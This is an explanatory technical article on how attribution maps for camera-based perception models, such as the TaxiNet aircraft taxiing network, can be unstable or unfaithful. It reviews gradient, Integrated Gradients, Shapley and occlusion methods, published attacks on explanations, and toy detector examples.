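# Faithfulness and stability of explanations for perception models in safety-critical control

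## What is a perception model, and what does an explanation of it claim?

A perception model is a neural network that turns sensor data, usually camera images, into a quantity a control system can act on, such as the label "pedestrian", the distance to an obstacle, or an aircraft's position on a runway. Cars, aircraft and robots use these networks for tasks where a wrong output can injure people. The networks have thousands or millions of parameters, and nobody can tell by reading them why a particular image led to a particular output. Many explanation methods are designed to answer that question once the model has produced its output. Most of them produce an attribution map, also called a saliency map, which gives every pixel or region of the image a score for how much it contributed to the output.

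These maps can go wrong in at least two ways. A change to the image too small for a person to notice can change the map substantially while the network's prediction stays the same, which researchers call a lack of stability. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2025) addresses this problem. A map can also omit something the network relied on, which researchers describe as a lack of faithfulness. These errors become serious when an alarm, a trajectory planner or a human operator acts on the explanation, because they can then affect how the vehicle moves.

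### From the camera to the steering

*Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) divides the work of an automated car into perception, situation interpretation, planning and control. A simpler system can steer an aircraft along a painted line. A camera takes a picture, a perception model estimates where the aircraft is, and a controller converts the estimate into a steering angle. The aircraft then moves, which changes the next picture. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop.

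TaxiNet is a much-studied example. Boeing developed it as an experimental taxiing system for a project of DARPA, the US military's research agency, and Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, describe how it works. A forward-facing camera sits on the right wing. From each image the network estimates two numbers: the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the line. ("Error" here means the aircraft's deviation from the line, whether or not the network has made a mistake.) A handwritten controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. In the version that Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*,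 analysed, a simulated Cessna taxis at 5 metres per second and the whole controller fits on one line:

φ = −0.74 p − 0.44 θ

Here p is the estimated cross-track error in metres, θ the estimated heading error in degrees and φ the steering angle in degrees. The aircraft's true position and heading then change according to

p ← p + v Δt sin θ  and  θ ← θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

where v is the speed, Δt the time step and L the distance between the front and back wheels, 5 metres.

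Under these equations, a constant bias in the network's position estimate leads to a constant displacement of the same size. Suppose the aircraft is on the line and pointing straight down it, but the position estimate is one metre too high. The controller steers 0.74 degrees to correct a deviation that does not exist. If the same error persists from frame to frame, the steering angle settles at zero only when the estimated position is zero, which leaves the aircraft one metre off the line, on the side opposite the original estimate.

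The limit on how far the aircraft may stray depends on who sets it. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses looser limits that the team's industrial partner supplied. Under these, the system fails if the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the line, which takes it off the taxiway, or turns more than 35 degrees from it. All of these limits apply to the whole control loop. For the network alone, the same team counts an estimate as misbehaviour if it is off by more than 1.0 metre in position or 5 degrees in heading. One such error may do no harm if the next estimate corrects it.

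TaxiNet, at least in its early form, failed often. Fremont and colleagues ran over 4,000 simulations of 30 seconds each, varying the weather, the time of day and the starting position. They required only that the aircraft come within 1.5 metres of the line within ten seconds and then stay there. It did so in 55.2% of runs, and in 9.1% it left the runway. The team then repeated the failing cases with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. Every case now met the requirement, so the failures came from the perception model rather than the controller.

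Researchers identified two of the causes by changing the scene. On clear afternoons, the aircraft's own shadow crossed the picture and tracking became erratic. When Fremont and colleagues switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, found starting positions from which the aircraft steered towards a marking at the side of the runway and went over the edge. When they covered the marking with a patch in the runway's colour, the aircraft taxied correctly. Such results are useful for studying explanations because they establish by experiment what the network depended on, and an attribution map for the same frames should agree with them.

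For the taxiing task, Katz and colleagues trained a generative network to draw runway images for any given position, and formally proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for every image this generator can draw. This is consistent with the failures above because the proof concerns a small network and images modelled on one 200-metre stretch of runway. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, have since trained a more accurate image generator for the same task, and applied the approach to a car that must brake for an obstacle. They point out that no formal guarantee connects the generated images to those of a real camera. A proof that the aircraft stays on the runway also doesn't show which pixels the network used.

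### When two predictions count as the same

An explanation always concerns a particular output, and networks for the taxiing task produce different kinds of output. The full-size network that Păsăreanu and colleagues examined takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels and returns continuous numbers, a task called regression. To simplify their analysis, they sorted these numbers into five classes of position and three of heading. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes a classifier, which outputs such classes directly. A much smaller network in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) takes an image of 8 by 16 pixels and outputs a rudder command, because its last layer incorporates the steering law.

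For a classifier, "the same prediction" has a plain meaning: the highest-scoring class is the same for both images. For a regression network almost any change to the image moves the output a little, and the phrase needs a tolerance ε. Two images x and x′ count as giving the same prediction if

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε

where f is the network's output. A change to the image that meets this condition, or that leaves a classifier's class as it was, is a prediction-preserving change.

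The choice of ε matters. The 1.0-metre limit from Păsăreanu and colleagues seems a natural candidate, and it is smaller than the network's average position error of 1.185 metres on their 11,108 test images, but a lasting shift of one metre uses up two thirds of Boeing's 1.5-metre margin. Classes also have a built-in tolerance. Five position classes that cover 16 metres are 3.2 metres wide on average, so the underlying estimate can move by a metre or more within one class, while a shift of a centimetre across a boundary counts as a new prediction.

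The choice of output matters just as much. In the steering law, if the position estimate rises by 1 metre and the heading estimate falls by about 1.7 degrees, the two changes cancel out and φ stays the same. An image change with that effect would alter both outputs of a network that predicts position and heading, but not the output of a network that predicts a rudder command.

### How the explanations are computed

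Here f(x) is a single number, such as the score of one class or the estimated cross-track error, and aᵢ is the attribution a method gives pixel i. Many methods compare the image with a baseline, a set of values, such as black or blurred pixels, that represent a missing input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), traces much of the disagreement between methods to choices such as which baseline to use.

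The input gradient is the simplest attribution:

aᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The gradient with respect to pixel i measures how fast the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, and computing it takes one backward pass through the network. Its weakness is that it depends only on how the network behaves very close to the input x. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though raising x from 0 to 2 caused the output's entire increase from 0 to 1.

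Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed instead, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the image:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The attributions then sum exactly to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, and in the example x receives the full credit of 1. However, the attributions depend on the baseline. For f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey show that the baseline (0, 0) splits the credit equally between x₁ and x₂, whereas (1, 0) gives all of it to x₂. Both attributions are correct because each explains the change from a different baseline.

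For image classifiers, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline because its class score is close to zero and can be treated as neutral. That reasoning carries over badly to TaxiNet, where a cross-track error of zero means that the aircraft is on the centreline. A black baseline also gives every fully black pixel an attribution of zero, however the network uses that pixel, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. This is a drawback for TaxiNet because shadows are known to mislead it.

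*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method that works on the network's last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Each channel k of that layer is a small grid Aᵏ that records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of f over each grid to get a weight αₖ, and forms the map

max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

which software then enlarges to the size of the image. The result is coarse. The maximum discards everything that counts against the output, which makes sense for the score of a class. Cross-track error has a sign, though, so a single Grad-CAM map keeps only the regions that push the estimate towards one side of the runway, and an engineer needs a second map, for −f, to see the rest.

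LIME uses only the perception model's inputs and outputs. It hides random combinations of image regions, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to images closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Let v(S) be the network's output when only the features in the set S are present. The attribution of feature i is the average amount by which it raises v when features join one at a time, over all possible orders:

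aᵢ = Σₛ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and d is the number of features. An exact calculation needs 2ᵈ evaluations, which is too many even for the 128 pixels of the small taxiing network. Software therefore samples some of the orders or treats whole regions as single features.

Masking methods cover parts of the image and watch the output. The oldest, occlusion, slides a patch across the picture and records f(x) minus the output for the covered image. RISE uses N random masks, each of which leaves any given pixel visible with probability p:

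aᵢ = (1/Np) · Σₙ f(x under mask n) · zₙᵢ

where zₙᵢ is 1 if mask n leaves pixel i visible and 0 if it does not. A pixel scores highly if the output tends to be high whenever that pixel is in view. The patch that Chakraborty and Bansal laid over the runway marking was in effect an occlusion test, except that they watched where the aircraft went as well as what the network put out.

Some explanations are sets of inputs, rules or sentences rather than maps of scores. A sufficient set is a group of inputs that determines the output, within stated limits, whatever values the remaining inputs take. For small taxiing networks, a formal verifier can prove that a set is sufficient. The Anchors method looks for a looser version of a sufficient set, a rule under which the prediction stays the same with high probability. A necessary set is a group of inputs whose removal or change alters the output.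 Recent driving models also generate written reasons, such as "slowing down because a pedestrian is crossing", along with a planned path.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model's output depended on, and plausible to the degree that it looks reasonable to a person. People easily confuse the two, and some tests of faithfulness measure plausibility instead. A common one checks whether a map's highest scores fall inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. As Sarpong and Commey note, the network may have relied on something outside the box, in which case a map that stays inside it passes the test but is wrong about the network.

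In the runway example, a map that highlights the centreline in the frames where the aircraft heads for the edge would look right to almost any viewer, but it would hide the cause of the accident. That cause is the side marking, and a map that highlighted it would look like a fault in the explanation software.

Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when the input changes slightly and the prediction does not change. A usual measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest distance between the maps for x and for any image y within a radius r of it:

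max ‖a(y) − a(x)‖  over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

To measure stability in the sense used here, one counts only those images y that give the same prediction as x.

High stability is easy to achieve and does not show that an explanation carries any information about the model. Because the camera is fixed to the wing, the centreline appears in much the same part of the picture whenever the aircraft taxis normally. A program could ignore the network and return, for every frame, one stored picture with a bright strip in that place. Its max-sensitivity would be zero at every radius, and most viewers would find the picture plausible, but it would return the same picture for a network with random weights. Some real methods come close to this. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the input gradient that suppresses negative signals, produces visually similar maps before and after random numbers replace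 the weights of a trained image classifier, according to experiments that Sarpong and Commey review.

A faithful map can be unstable. Suppose a model f outputs the larger of two pixel values. For the image (1.00, 0.99), the output is 1 and the gradient gives all the credit to the first pixel. Changing each pixel by 0.01, to (0.99, 1.00), leaves the output at 1 but moves all the credit to the second pixel. Both maps correctly identify the pixel that set the output. The instability comes from the model, whose dependence on the pixels changed abruptly, and a method that smoothed out this change would hide it. A low stability score can therefore mean either that the explanation method is unstable or that the network reaches the same output in different ways, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

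### What people want explanations for

How much each of these properties matters depends on how the explanation is used. A developer debugging a network wants faithfulness above all, and learns most from maps that look implausible, such as one that highlights a shadow, because they can reveal problems before the aircraft moves. Someone analyzing a failure needs to know only what would have had to be different for the vehicle to stay on course. Chakraborty and Bansal answered this question largely by hand, inspecting and editing images, and they name automating that step as future work.

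An operator display shows a person the explanation during operation or shortly afterwards. Sundararajan and colleagues imagine a doctor who sees which part of a scan led to a recommendation and can compensate for the model's weaknesses. The doctor has time to look at the scan again, but someone supervising a moving vehicle may have only a few seconds. A plausible but unfaithful map is then worse than no map, because it gives the supervisor a reason to trust a wrong output.

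Other systems could use explanations without a person reading them. A runtime monitor, a component that watches the model during operation, could raise an alarm when the explanation for a frame looks abnormal and trigger a fallback such as braking. Păsăreanu and colleagues gave TaxiNet a related run-time check, which tests rules about the network's internal activity. A trajectory planner could also take the explanation as an input and slow down when the network appears to rely on the wrong part of the scene. Stability matters far more in these uses than when a developer reads the explanation, because any spurious jump in the map could cause a false alarm or a needless change of path, even if the position estimate is right in every frame.

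Finally, a manufacturer may offer explanations to a regulator as safety evidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed failure probabilities for TaxiNet, with confidence intervals, for developers and regulators to examine. A few persuasive heat maps are much weaker evidence, because each one concerns a single frame and the regulator has to decide about every frame the camera will record.

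## How can an explanation change when the classification does not?

The model from the last section that outputs the larger of two pixel values becomes an obstacle detector once it has a threshold. Let it compute the score

s = max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

and report an obstacle when s exceeds 0.5. ReLU(z), a building block of many image networks, equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The image (0.81, 0.80) has a score of 0.81. So does (0.80, 0.81), and the detector reports an obstacle both times. The gradient, however, flips from (1, 0) to (0, 1), as before.

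Switching off the detection would require darkening both pixels to 0.5, a change about thirty times as large as the 0.01 change that flipped the map. The closer the two pixel values are, the smaller the change needed to flip the map. For the image (0.801, 0.800), a change of 0.001 is enough.

Other methods react differently to the same move. With a black image, (0, 0), as the baseline, they give these attributions:

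| Method | At (0.81, 0.80) | At (0.80, 0.81) |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients | (0.81, 0) | (0, 0.81) |
| Occlusion of one pixel | (0.01, 0) | (0, 0.01) |
| Shapley values | (0.41, 0.40) | (0.40, 0.41) |

Shapley values barely change because they also count the case in which the other pixel is absent, where either pixel can produce a high score alone. The occlusion map flips, but its scores are tiny, which is correct because covering either pixel makes almost no difference. Software that rescales every map to full brightness for display would hide how small these scores are and make the flip look as drastic as the gradient's.

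### Why the slope can change when the score does not

A class label depends only on the sign of a margin, here s − 0.5, whereas a gradient explanation depends on the local slope. For a small change δ to the image, a smooth score and its gradient become approximately

s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + ∇s · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

∇s(x + δ) ≈ ∇s(x) + Hδ

where ∇s is the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the slope changes in each direction. If δ is at right angles to the gradient, the term ∇s · δ is zero. The score then changes only in proportion to the square of δ, while the gradient changes in proportion to δ itself. A small step in such a direction can therefore alter the map a great deal and leave the score nearly as it was.

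In a ReLU network, H is zero almost everywhere, and the gradient changes abruptly at kinks such as the line x₁ = x₂. Researchers often replace ReLU(z) with softplus, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)), a smooth approximation that approaches ReLU as β grows. With β = 100, moving the detector's input from (0.805, 0.805) to (0.815, 0.795) raises the score by only 0.004 but changes the gradient from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.88, 0.12).

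Labels place very few limits on gradients, even if one knows the label of every possible input. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves this for two-class classifiers. Given any such classifier and almost any unrelated function g, one can add a constant to g within each region where the classifier gives one label, so that the sign of g matches that label. Adding a constant does not change the slope, so the result is a second classifier with the same labels as the first and the gradients of g, except in an arbitrarily thin band around the decision boundary.

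The proof relies on the many ways a network can change without changing its label, and a network that outputs a position in metres can change in fewer ways without changing its output. But camera images fill only a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel combinations. According to a theorem in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020), a function on such a surface can be extended to the whole space with freely chosen slopes at right angles to the surface. Two networks that estimate a taxiing aircraft's position could therefore give the same output for every image the camera can produce and still have very different gradient maps.

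### Searching for a damaging change

An attacker, or an engineer testing a system, can look for the worst case by solving an optimisation problem:

maximise D(a(x), a(x + δ))

subject to |δᵢ| ≤ r for every pixel i, and the same predicted class for x and x + δ

Here a(x) is the attribution map, D measures how much two maps differ, and r limits the change to each pixel. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, set up the search in this form. Their program took 300 small steps, each in the direction that increased D, and cut any pixel's change back to r if it went over. It then returned the image whose map had changed most, out of those that kept their class. For D they tried the credit lost by the k highest-scoring pixels, the distance the map's centre of mass moved, and the credit gained by a region chosen in advance. Using the third measure, they moved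 the map for a picture of a trailer truck onto a cloud above the truck.

The team attacked input gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that passes credit backwards through the network based on how each unit's activity differs from its activity on a reference image. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network called SqueezeNet had classified correctly, and smaller images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. With r = 8, on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, no label changed and the network's confidence hardly moved. For comparison, they also randomly added or subtracted 8 at every pixel. After this random change alone, the old and new ImageNet maps shared on average less than 30% of their 1,000 highest-scoring pixels, for all three methods. The deliberate search reduced the overlap much further. Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to attack.

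The 30% figure overstates how harmful random noise would look to a viewer. Ghorbani and colleagues also report that noise reshuffled the top pixels in the maps but did not substantially change the maps' overall shape. The measured stability therefore depends on the choice of score.

Explanations based on training examples instead of pixels were fragile too. The team attacked influence functions, which estimate how strongly each training image affected a prediction, in a network that distinguishes roses from sunflowers. After the attack, an average of only two of the five most influential training images remained in the top five.

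To explain these results, Ghorbani and colleagues first considered a single layer, s = g(w · x), where w is a list of weights and g a curved function. If every pixel moves by r in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, the relative change in each pixel's importance is proportional to r times the sum of the absolute weights. With weights of equal size and a fixed overall length, that sum grows with the square root of the number of inputs. It would be about 11 for the 128-pixel taxiing network described earlier and about 465 for the full-size network, which has 216,000 inputs. This fits the team's finding that the larger ImageNet pictures were more fragile than those of CIFAR-10. But the single-layer model cannot be the whole explanation, because every pixel's importance changes by the same factor, so a map scaled to a fixed total, as theirs were, would not change at all. The proportions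 can shift only if the network has several hidden units whose influence changes separately.

With hidden units, the input change that most affects the explanation can also differ from the one that most affects the prediction. In the single-layer model, the same direction changes both fastest. In a two-layer network whose hidden units respond to unrelated patterns, the map changes fastest along the pattern of a single unit, while the score changes fastest along a mixture of all of them. Ghorbani and colleagues then measured the angle between the two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and concluded that the two kinds of fragility can be orthogonal. The directions are at right angles in the smooth version of the obstacle detector on the line x₁ = x₂, where the score changes fastest when both pixels brighten together and the map changes fastest when one brightens and the other darkens by the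 same amount.

Training a network to resist attacks on its labels can also make its explanations more stable. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, compared ordinary ImageNet classifiers with robust versions trained to withstand small adversarial changes. They added random noise to the images and compared each network's gradient maps before and after. Measured by rank correlation, the robust networks' maps were about 36 times as similar as the ordinary networks' maps. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the ordinary networks' average must have been below 0.03. The training also reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.6% to 56.3%.

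### Curvature and chosen target maps

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went beyond disturbing a map and made it match a target of their choice. They adjusted the image x′ to minimise

‖a(x′) − t‖² + γ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

where t is the target map, f the network's full list of outputs and γ a weight. The first term pulls the map towards the target and the second holds the output in place. In one demonstration a photograph of a dog received the map of a cat. In another the map turned into a line of text stating that someone had manipulated it.

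The team tested the attack on 100 images for each of six explanation methods, including Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, using the VGG-16 network. Every image kept its class, and the median change in the output was about 0.001. Results were comparable for three other network designs, and the attack also worked on CIFAR-10. It succeeded even with guided backpropagation, whose maps, as described earlier, look much the same when random numbers replace the network's weights. Evidently, a method's maps can depend little on the weights and still be easy to manipulate by changing the image.

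Their geometric account starts from the set of all images with the same output, which forms a surface in the space of images. The gradient always stands at right angles to this surface. An attacker who moves along the surface keeps the output constant, and the gradient turns as fast as the surface bends. For a softplus network whose gradient does not shrink to zero nearby, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that

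‖n(x′) − n(x)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(x, x′) ≤ β C · d(x, x′)

where n is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ the strongest curvature of the surface in the neighbourhood, d the distance travelled along the surface, and C a constant that depends on the weights.

For the obstacle detector, the "surface" of images with a score of 0.81 is a line with a right-angled corner. It runs up the vertical line x₁ = 0.81 to the point (0.81, 0.81), then left along a horizontal line. The path along it from (0.81, 0.80) to (0.80, 0.81) is 0.02 long, and the gradient turns by 90 degrees at the corner. A smooth network could make the same turn over this distance only if its curvature reached at least 71 somewhere on the path. The curvature at a ReLU's kink has no upper limit.

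The theorem limits how much a gradient map can change, but it does not prove that a given network comes close to that limit, and it does not cover methods such as guided backpropagation. The evidence that large changes occur in practice comes from the experiments. The bound also suggests a remedy, computing the explanation with a smaller β, which is discussed later with the other defences.

### What later attacks added

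Both studies used convolutional networks from the 2010s. Many current vision systems use transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate every patch to the others, and attacks work on these too. *eXIAA* (2025) altered three kinds of attribution map for an older convolutional network and a vision transformer. Except at the strongest settings, confidence in the original class changed by less than 5% on average.

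Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attacked three versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP's maps show how closely each patch of an image matches a phrase. The attack moved the highlighted area from a bench to the wall behind it, for example, while no class probability changed by more than 0.004. Its effect varied greatly between datasets. The overlap between the top patches before and after the attack, measured as their intersection divided by their union, was 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet but 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs. On ImageNet, the attack also changed the internal vector that two of the three models use to summarise the whole image, reducing its cosine similarity with the original to about 0.81, even though the label stayed the same.

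The robustness of an explanation also depends on the network's architecture. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks and found that Grad-CAM and its relatives are not very robust on transformers in which every patch attends to every other. Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers into one map, was consistently stable but poor at locating the object. Attacks therefore still succeed on newer networks, as they did in the early results, but the size of their effect varies with the network, method and set of pictures. All of these experiments let the attacker digitally edit still photographs, which gives much more control over the pixels than placing an object beside a road.

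### Changes that need no attacker

Developers can alter a map without meaning to when they change how a system stores its images. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the first layer to cancel the shift:

w · (x + m) + (b − w · m) = w · x + b

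where w and b are the weights and constant of a first-layer unit and m is the shift. The two networks give the same output for every digit and have the same gradients. Gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, nevertheless produced different maps. A white pixel has the value 1 in the first version and 0 in the second, where its attribution disappears. An engineer who moves the subtraction of an average brightness from the camera software into the network's first layer makes the same kind of change. (This is different from brighter sunlight, which changes the image without any compensation in the network and may well change the prediction.)

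Integrated Gradients changed too when its baseline was the number zero, because zero represents black in one version of the data and white in the other. With a baseline set to the darkest value in the data, the maps matched. This fix fails when the shift varies across the image. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern and adjusted the model's first layer to cancel it, both baselines gave altered maps. They also constructed a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear as the explanation for a digit.

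Some methods can give a different map even when the image and the network stay the same. LIME hides random combinations of image regions, and with 50 regions it samples only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10¹⁵ possible combinations. Bansal and colleagues reran it on 1,735 ImageNet pictures, changing only the random seed, which determines the combinations it draws. On a structural similarity index, where 1 means identical, the maps averaged 0.56 for ResNet-50 and 0.59 for GoogLeNet. They were much more alike on a measure that compares the directions of edges, probably because the outlines of the regions stay the same. Fixing the seed makes a map repeatable, but gives no reason to prefer it to a map from another seed.

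Settings that involve no randomness can change an explanation just as much. One example is the patch size used in occlusion, whose effect Bansal and colleagues showed with a tennis ball on an empty background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels all gave blank maps because the network could still recognise the visible part. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted square grew with the patch and became larger than the ball. A vehicle's camera sees the same obstacle at many distances, so no single patch size suits them all.

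Newer explanation methods that train a second model add another random seed, which can change the explanation. *AtomEx* (2026) trains a simpler model to imitate a vision transformer by scoring groups of image regions. Models trained with three different seeds imitated the same transformer about equally well, with 97% to 99.8% fidelity. Most groups had a counterpart under another seed, but the overlap ranged from 0.33 to 0.85, compared with about 0.05 for unrelated images. The groups for school buses were nearly the same across seeds, but for beagles, one seed produced a group that isolated the muzzle and another did not.

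Retraining the perception model itself also changes its explanations. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) repeatedly trained the same network designs on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, varying only the random seed, the order of the data or the dropout rate (the share of units randomly switched off during training). They then fitted a simple classifier to tell two trained networks' explanations apart. Consistency ranged from 0%, if the classifier always succeeded, to 100%, if it did no better than guessing. Neural networks averaged about 33%, while support vector machines, an older type of model whose training involves much less chance, reached 94%.

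Watson and colleagues' 33% reflects how well a classifier could separate two sets of maps, not how many highlighted pixels two networks share. A classifier can separate maps by a slight but systematic difference, and they scored theirs on the same maps they had used to fit it, which makes separation look easier. Black and colleagues measured agreement more directly. On a small credit-risk dataset, networks of similar accuracy agreed, on average, on fewer than two of their five most important features. For images, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) reports that individual maps vary between training runs, but that correlations computed over whole image regions stayed stable across seeds for two common networks. A developer comparing successive versions of a perception model can therefore put more trust in region-level patterns across many images than in the map of a single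 frame.

### When a changed map is correct

Ghorbani and colleagues gave the main reply to their own results. As with the two-pixel model earlier, each map correctly shows how sensitive the network is at the image it explains, so the fault is in the network.

The reply is right about small changes to the obstacle detector's input. At (0.81, 0.80), brightening the first pixel raises the score and brightening the second by 0.005 has no effect, as the gradient (1, 0) implies. But brightening the second pixel by 0.05 raises the score from 0.81 to 0.85, even though that pixel's attribution was zero. The map is accurate only up to the kink, which is 0.01 away. Whether that is enough depends on which changes the user cares about, and the differences between two camera frames are usually much larger than 0.01.

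A change in the map can be useful if it reflects a real change in the network's sensitivity. For example, the gradient map of a taxiing network might move from the centreline to the aircraft's shadow between two frames while the position estimate stays the same. This may be the first sign that the shadow is about to disturb the estimate. An engineer can test the map by making the shadow slightly lighter in both frames. If the map is right, the estimate should change more in the second frame.

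The same defence works for many retrained networks, since they are different functions and may rely on different parts of the image. Watson and colleagues likewise attribute the inconsistency they measured to the way neural networks learn. The defence does not work when only LIME's random seed changes, because the image and the network stay the same. For the shifted digits, it works only if the explanation includes its baseline. A user who sees only the two maps cannot know that one compares the digit with a black image and the other with a white one.

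The reply also fails when someone asks why the detector reported an obstacle at all. At (0.81, 0.80), either pixel is bright enough to trigger the report on its own, and the detector stops reporting an obstacle only when both fall to 0.5 or below. Yet each of the two gradient maps gives one of these pixels a score of zero.

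## How can an explanation leave out inputs the model relied on?

The obstacle detector from the last section computes the score s = max(x₁, x₂). For the image (0.81, 0.80), blackening either pixel alone lowers the score by at most 0.01, but blackening both lowers it by 0.81. Anyone who blackened only one pixel at a time would conclude that the detector hardly depends on the image.

The omission happens because the two pixels are redundant, meaning they carry the same evidence and either can replace the other. Integrated Gradients gives the first pixel, x₁, all the credit because it is brighter than x₂ at every step from black to the full image, so the gradient is always (1, 0). Shapley values credit both pixels because they average over the two orders in which the pixels can be added. If x₁ comes first, it adds 0.81 and x₂ then adds nothing. If x₂ comes first, it adds 0.80 and x₁ adds the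 last 0.01. The averages are 0.41 for x₁ and 0.40 for x₂.

All of these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The table compares them with the numbers for a second detector, min(x₁, x₂), which responds only when both pixels are bright.

| Question | Calculation | max(x₁, x₂) | min(x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far does the score fall if this pixel alone goes black? | Remove one pixel | (0.01, 0) | (0.80, 0.80) |
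| How far does it fall if both go black? | Remove both | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Which pixel drives the score as the whole image brightens evenly from black? | Integrated Gradients | (0.81, 0) | (0, 0.80) |
| How much does this pixel add on average, if pixels appear one by one in random order? | Shapley values | (0.41, 0.40) | (0.40, 0.40) |

The two detectors have almost the same Shapley values, although dirt on one pixel would stop the second detector from working but not the first. An engineer worried about dirt therefore needs the single removals, and one who wants to know what would make the first detector miss an obstacle needs the joint removal. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case, min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), where Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ and Shapley values split it equally. They call preferring one result "somewhat subjective", but the choice is less subjective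 once the user has decided which question to answer.

Redundancy is common in camera images because an obstacle usually covers many pixels, as the tennis ball in the last section did. Testing every pair of pixels is feasible for the small taxiing network, whose input has 8,128 pairs. The full-size network's input has about 23 billion, and testing them all would still miss evidence that appears in three places. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and it gives a positive result for scores assigned to whole groups. For the obstacle detector, a single score of 0.81 for the pair would be accurate, but someone would first have to know which inputs to group.

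### Saturation and the choice of baseline

As the earlier one-variable example showed, a gradient can miss an input that has already had its full effect. With several inputs the result is more misleading, because a minor input takes the important one's place on the map. Take

s = min(0.5, x₁) + 0.1 x₂

at the image (1, 1). The score is 0.6, and x₁ supplies 0.5 of it. Its contribution stopped growing at half brightness, however, so the gradient is (0, 0.1). Software that rescales the map for display would show x₂ at full brightness and x₁ as blank. Integrated Gradients gives (0.5, 0.1). Sundararajan and colleagues found the same weakness in guided backpropagation, which passes a signal back through a ReLU only if that ReLU is active for the image in question. The zero is still the right answer for someone who asks whether slight dimming of x₁ would matter, since the pixel could lose almost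 half its brightness without any effect.

Integrated Gradients can also leave out inputs the model relied on, because it gives no credit to pixels that match the baseline. A black baseline leaves out shadows, while a white one includes them but leaves out a white centreline. Averaging the two sets of attributions doesn't solve the problem. For a linear model f = wx, with black as 0 and white as 1, the attributions wx and w(x − 1) average to w(x − 0.5), which is zero for a mid-grey pixel, and much of a runway is grey. Using a blurred copy of the image as the baseline leaves out the interior of any large uniform area, because blurring doesn't change it.

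In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) overlaid a bright, translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs. They trained networks on two versions of the data that differed only in how brightness was encoded, with 1 meaning white in one version and black in the other. The networks classified equally well. Under the usual encoding, where 1 meant white, the watermark raised the importance of the area it covered. Under the reversed encoding, the watermark lowered that area's importance for two of the five attribution methods whatever the training data, and for Integrated Gradients in two of three training conditions. Integrated Gradients was probably affected for the same reason as with the shifted digits in the last section, since a baseline of zero now stood for white, which is close to the colour of the watermark.

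### Coarse maps and hidden scores

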